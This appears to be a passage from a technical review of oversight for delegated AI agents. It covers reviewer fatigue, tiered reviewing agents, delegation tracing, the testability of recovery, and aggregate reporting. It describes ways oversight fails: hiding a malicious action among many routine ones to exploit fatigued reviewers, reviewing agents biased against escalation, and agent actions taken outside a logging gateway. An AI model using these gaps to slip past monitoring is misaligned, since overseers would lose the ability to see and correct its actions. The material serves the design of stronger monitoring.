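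An attacker can exploit human overseers' fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A guard that escalated 26% of them kept stopping it until there were about 100 routine actions.

Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed fatigue formula, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. Real people also make mistakes when they are fresh. The labels are open to dispute too, because when a language model judged the same actions in three different roles, its judgments agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The percentages in the table are therefore no guide to where a company should set its threshold. The general point that unnecessary requests make the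 necessary ones less safe only assumes that reviewers become less accurate as their load grows.

### Tiers of reviewing agents

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested a three-tier hierarchy of reviewing agents on medical safety questions. The agents have roles such as nurse, physician and specialist, and each gives a risk level, a confidence score, its reasoning and a recommendation on whether to escalate. If any agent recommends escalation, the case goes to the next tier, which can accept it or send it back with feedback.

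The system outperformed the alternatives on four of five benchmarks. On medical triage with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 62.0%, while the next best methods scored 57.1%. Removing the lowest tier reduced performance the most and removing the highest reduced it the least, though the comparison is uneven because the lowest tier had three agents and the highest had one. But putting the strongest models in the lowest tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere, which fits the agent-scaling study's finding that a stronger worker helped more than a stronger orchestrator.

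The system can also send a case to a human for review. It often did so when its agents were more than 90% confident but rated the risk high or critical, so it escalated because of risk as well as doubt. In a separate study with clinicians, expert feedback raised triage accuracy from 40% to 60%.

Kim and colleagues also added agents told to rate risks as low and avoid escalating. Safety fell as the share of these agents grew, though the tiered system stayed safer than two rival systems. A person who only counts requests could easily miss this drop. If the company's middle level passes up 100 of its 1,000 daily cases, the count is the same whether it resolved the other 900 well or wrongly dismissed half of them. The benchmarks scored only final answers, so they don't show how much a person at the top would have known about the cases handled below.

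### Linking a failure to the request behind it

Even complete records may not show which request a failure belongs to. Suppose one booking worker is arranging the Lisbon trip and another trip for the same company. The airline's log contains two payments of 1,500 euros, an hour apart. The worker may have paid once for each trip, or it may have paid for Lisbon twice after a timeout and never paid for the other trip.

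An execution trace, which records which step triggered which, may not settle the question. Each payment could have its own trace, since an agent that retries often starts a new one. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that logs and traces can't in general show which actions belong to which delegation, meaning the authority that a person gave an agent for a particular job. If no entry names the delegation, different assignments of actions to delegations can produce exactly the same logs and traces. (The two assignments in their published example turn out to be identical, but swapping a single action between the jobs is enough to make the point.)

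Labelling each action with a session number doesn't solve this. One delegation can produce several sessions when an agent retries, and the agents it delegates to may start sessions of their own. The number also doesn't show that the transport agent got its authority from the trip planner, which got its own from the person's request.

Mishra and Sharad instead route tool calls through a gateway that attaches a delegation identifier to each action as it happens. A separate record links each delegation to the one it came from. The person's request might be delegation 7, the transport agent's job 7.2 and the booking worker's job 7.2.1. A search for delegation 7 would find the worker's payments even if they were spread across different systems and traces. The records show what agents did under a request, but not whether they meant to exceed it. The gateway also has to be the only route to the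 airline, because any bookings the worker makes through its own login to the airline's site will leave no delegation record.

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) describes what such a link can reveal in a case much like the Lisbon one. After a cancellation, an agent follows the rule "select the earliest feasible replacement flight" and proposes one that exceeds its limit on extra costs, so a control layer blocks the booking. A task report alone might contain only "recovery failed", which suggests that the agent can't find flights. The linked record shows the cancellation, the recovery plan, the breached limit and the refusal in sequence. An engineer reading it would leave the flight search alone and make the agent check the cost limit before proposing a flight.

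### How recovery multiplies what an agent can do

Engineers could rely less on live oversight if they had already tested every way an agent might recover from a failure. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated how many ways a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent could recover in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (2014).

Suppose a goal has two plans, and each plan can succeed in *S* ways and fail in *F* ways. Without recovery, the agent tries only one plan, so the goal can succeed in 2*S* ways and fail in 2*F* ways. With recovery, the agent can also fail at one plan and then succeed at the other. That adds 2*FS* ways to succeed, for a total of 2*S*(1 + *F*). The goal fails only if both plans fail, which can happen in 2*F*² ways.

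These numbers become the *S* and *F* of the level above, so they grow very quickly. The table assumes that every plan above the lowest level has two subgoals, with single actions before, between and after them.

| Levels of goals | Actions in the whole tree | Possible runs without recovery | Possible runs with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 14 | 34 | 2,946 |
| 3 | 62 | 742 | about 25 trillion |

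An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion possible runs. Real systems are less regular than these trees, so Winikoff and Cranefield also examined a 57-goal workflow system at the carmaker Daimler. It had 294,912 successful runs without recovery and nearly a trillion with recovery, even if each plan contained only one action.

Winikoff and Cranefield conclude that whole-system testing isn't feasible for planning agents that recover from failures. Removing recovery would make testing easier, but the agents could no longer cope with failures. Runs in which the top goal fails are especially hard to test because there are many of them and each is unlikely.

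A less demanding standard requires tests to exercise every branch at least once, rather than every combination of branches. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, found that 141 tests would be enough for the 62-action tree, and that switching off recovery barely changed that number. But these tests could miss problems that depend on what happened earlier. For example, buying train tickets may be a safe repair if the airline has refunded the flight, but may exceed the budget if it hasn't. A test suite could cover both the refund and the train purchase without ever combining them.

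A language-model agent that invents its own repairs has no fixed list of branches to test. Winikoff and Cranefield note that even a conventional agent has infinitely many possible runs if it may repeat a plan that has already failed. Most recoveries in a deployed system will therefore not have been tested in their exact form, and records from live use are often the only evidence of how they went.

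### A slowly worsening fault

Successful local repair can make a system look healthier than it is. If overseers judge the system by the failures that reach them, and local repair intercepts most failures without removing the cause, the system can deteriorate for a long time while the overseers' evidence hardly changes. The usual proposed solution is aggregate reporting, in which agents record every repair and overseers watch the totals without reading individual cases.

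A website that gradually becomes less reliable is a test of what overseers can see. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated how often a task fails when there are three levels of goals, each goal has three plans, and each plan above the lowest level has three subgoals. A run with no failures takes 25 actions. If each action has a 1% chance of failing, the task fails 22% of the time without recovery and 0.006% with it. At 5%, the task fails 72% of the time without recovery and 0.81% with it.

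The failure rate without recovery is also the share of tasks that need at least one repair, because both count the runs in which at least one action goes wrong. For a worker that does 50 such tasks a day, their equations give:

| Chance that an action fails | Tasks needing a repair each day | Average time between failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | about 320 days |
| 2% | 20 | 41 days |
| 3% | 27 | 12 days |
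| 5% | 36 | 2.5 days |

An overseer who sees only failed tasks might wait weeks for any sign that the website's error rate has doubled, although the number of repairs would nearly double on the first day. A company with 1,000 such workers would see failed tasks rise from about 3 a day to 25, so a large system is easier to monitor by its failures alone. The equations also assume that actions fail independently. If all three plans use the same website, they will tend to fail together, and more failures will reach the overseer than the equations predict.

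In this case aggregate reporting works if somebody looks at the totals. A program could monitor them and alert someone when they rise, but it needs a fixed baseline. If the share of tasks needing repair climbs from 22% to 72% over a year, it rises by about one percentage point a week. An alert that compares each week with the first month will go off, but one that compares each week with the previous week may not.

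Overseers also need the totals broken down by cause. Suppose the company uses 20 airline websites equally and the error rate on one of them rises from 1% to 20%. The overall rate rises only from 1% to about 2%, which could look like ordinary variation.

An overseer who only counts repairs would miss a fault that makes repairs worse but not more frequent. Suppose airlines cancel the same number of flights every month, so the repair count doesn't change, but each replacement costs 40 euros more and arrives later. Every repair stays within the transport agent's limits. The overseer would notice only if the report included the extra cost and delay, or if a reviewer compared a sample of repaired trips with the original requests.

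Aggregate reports also omit silent failures. If the website starts confirming bookings that it hasn't made, the repair and failure counts may both fall as the service gets worse. To catch this, somebody has to check a sample of apparently successful bookings against the airline's records.
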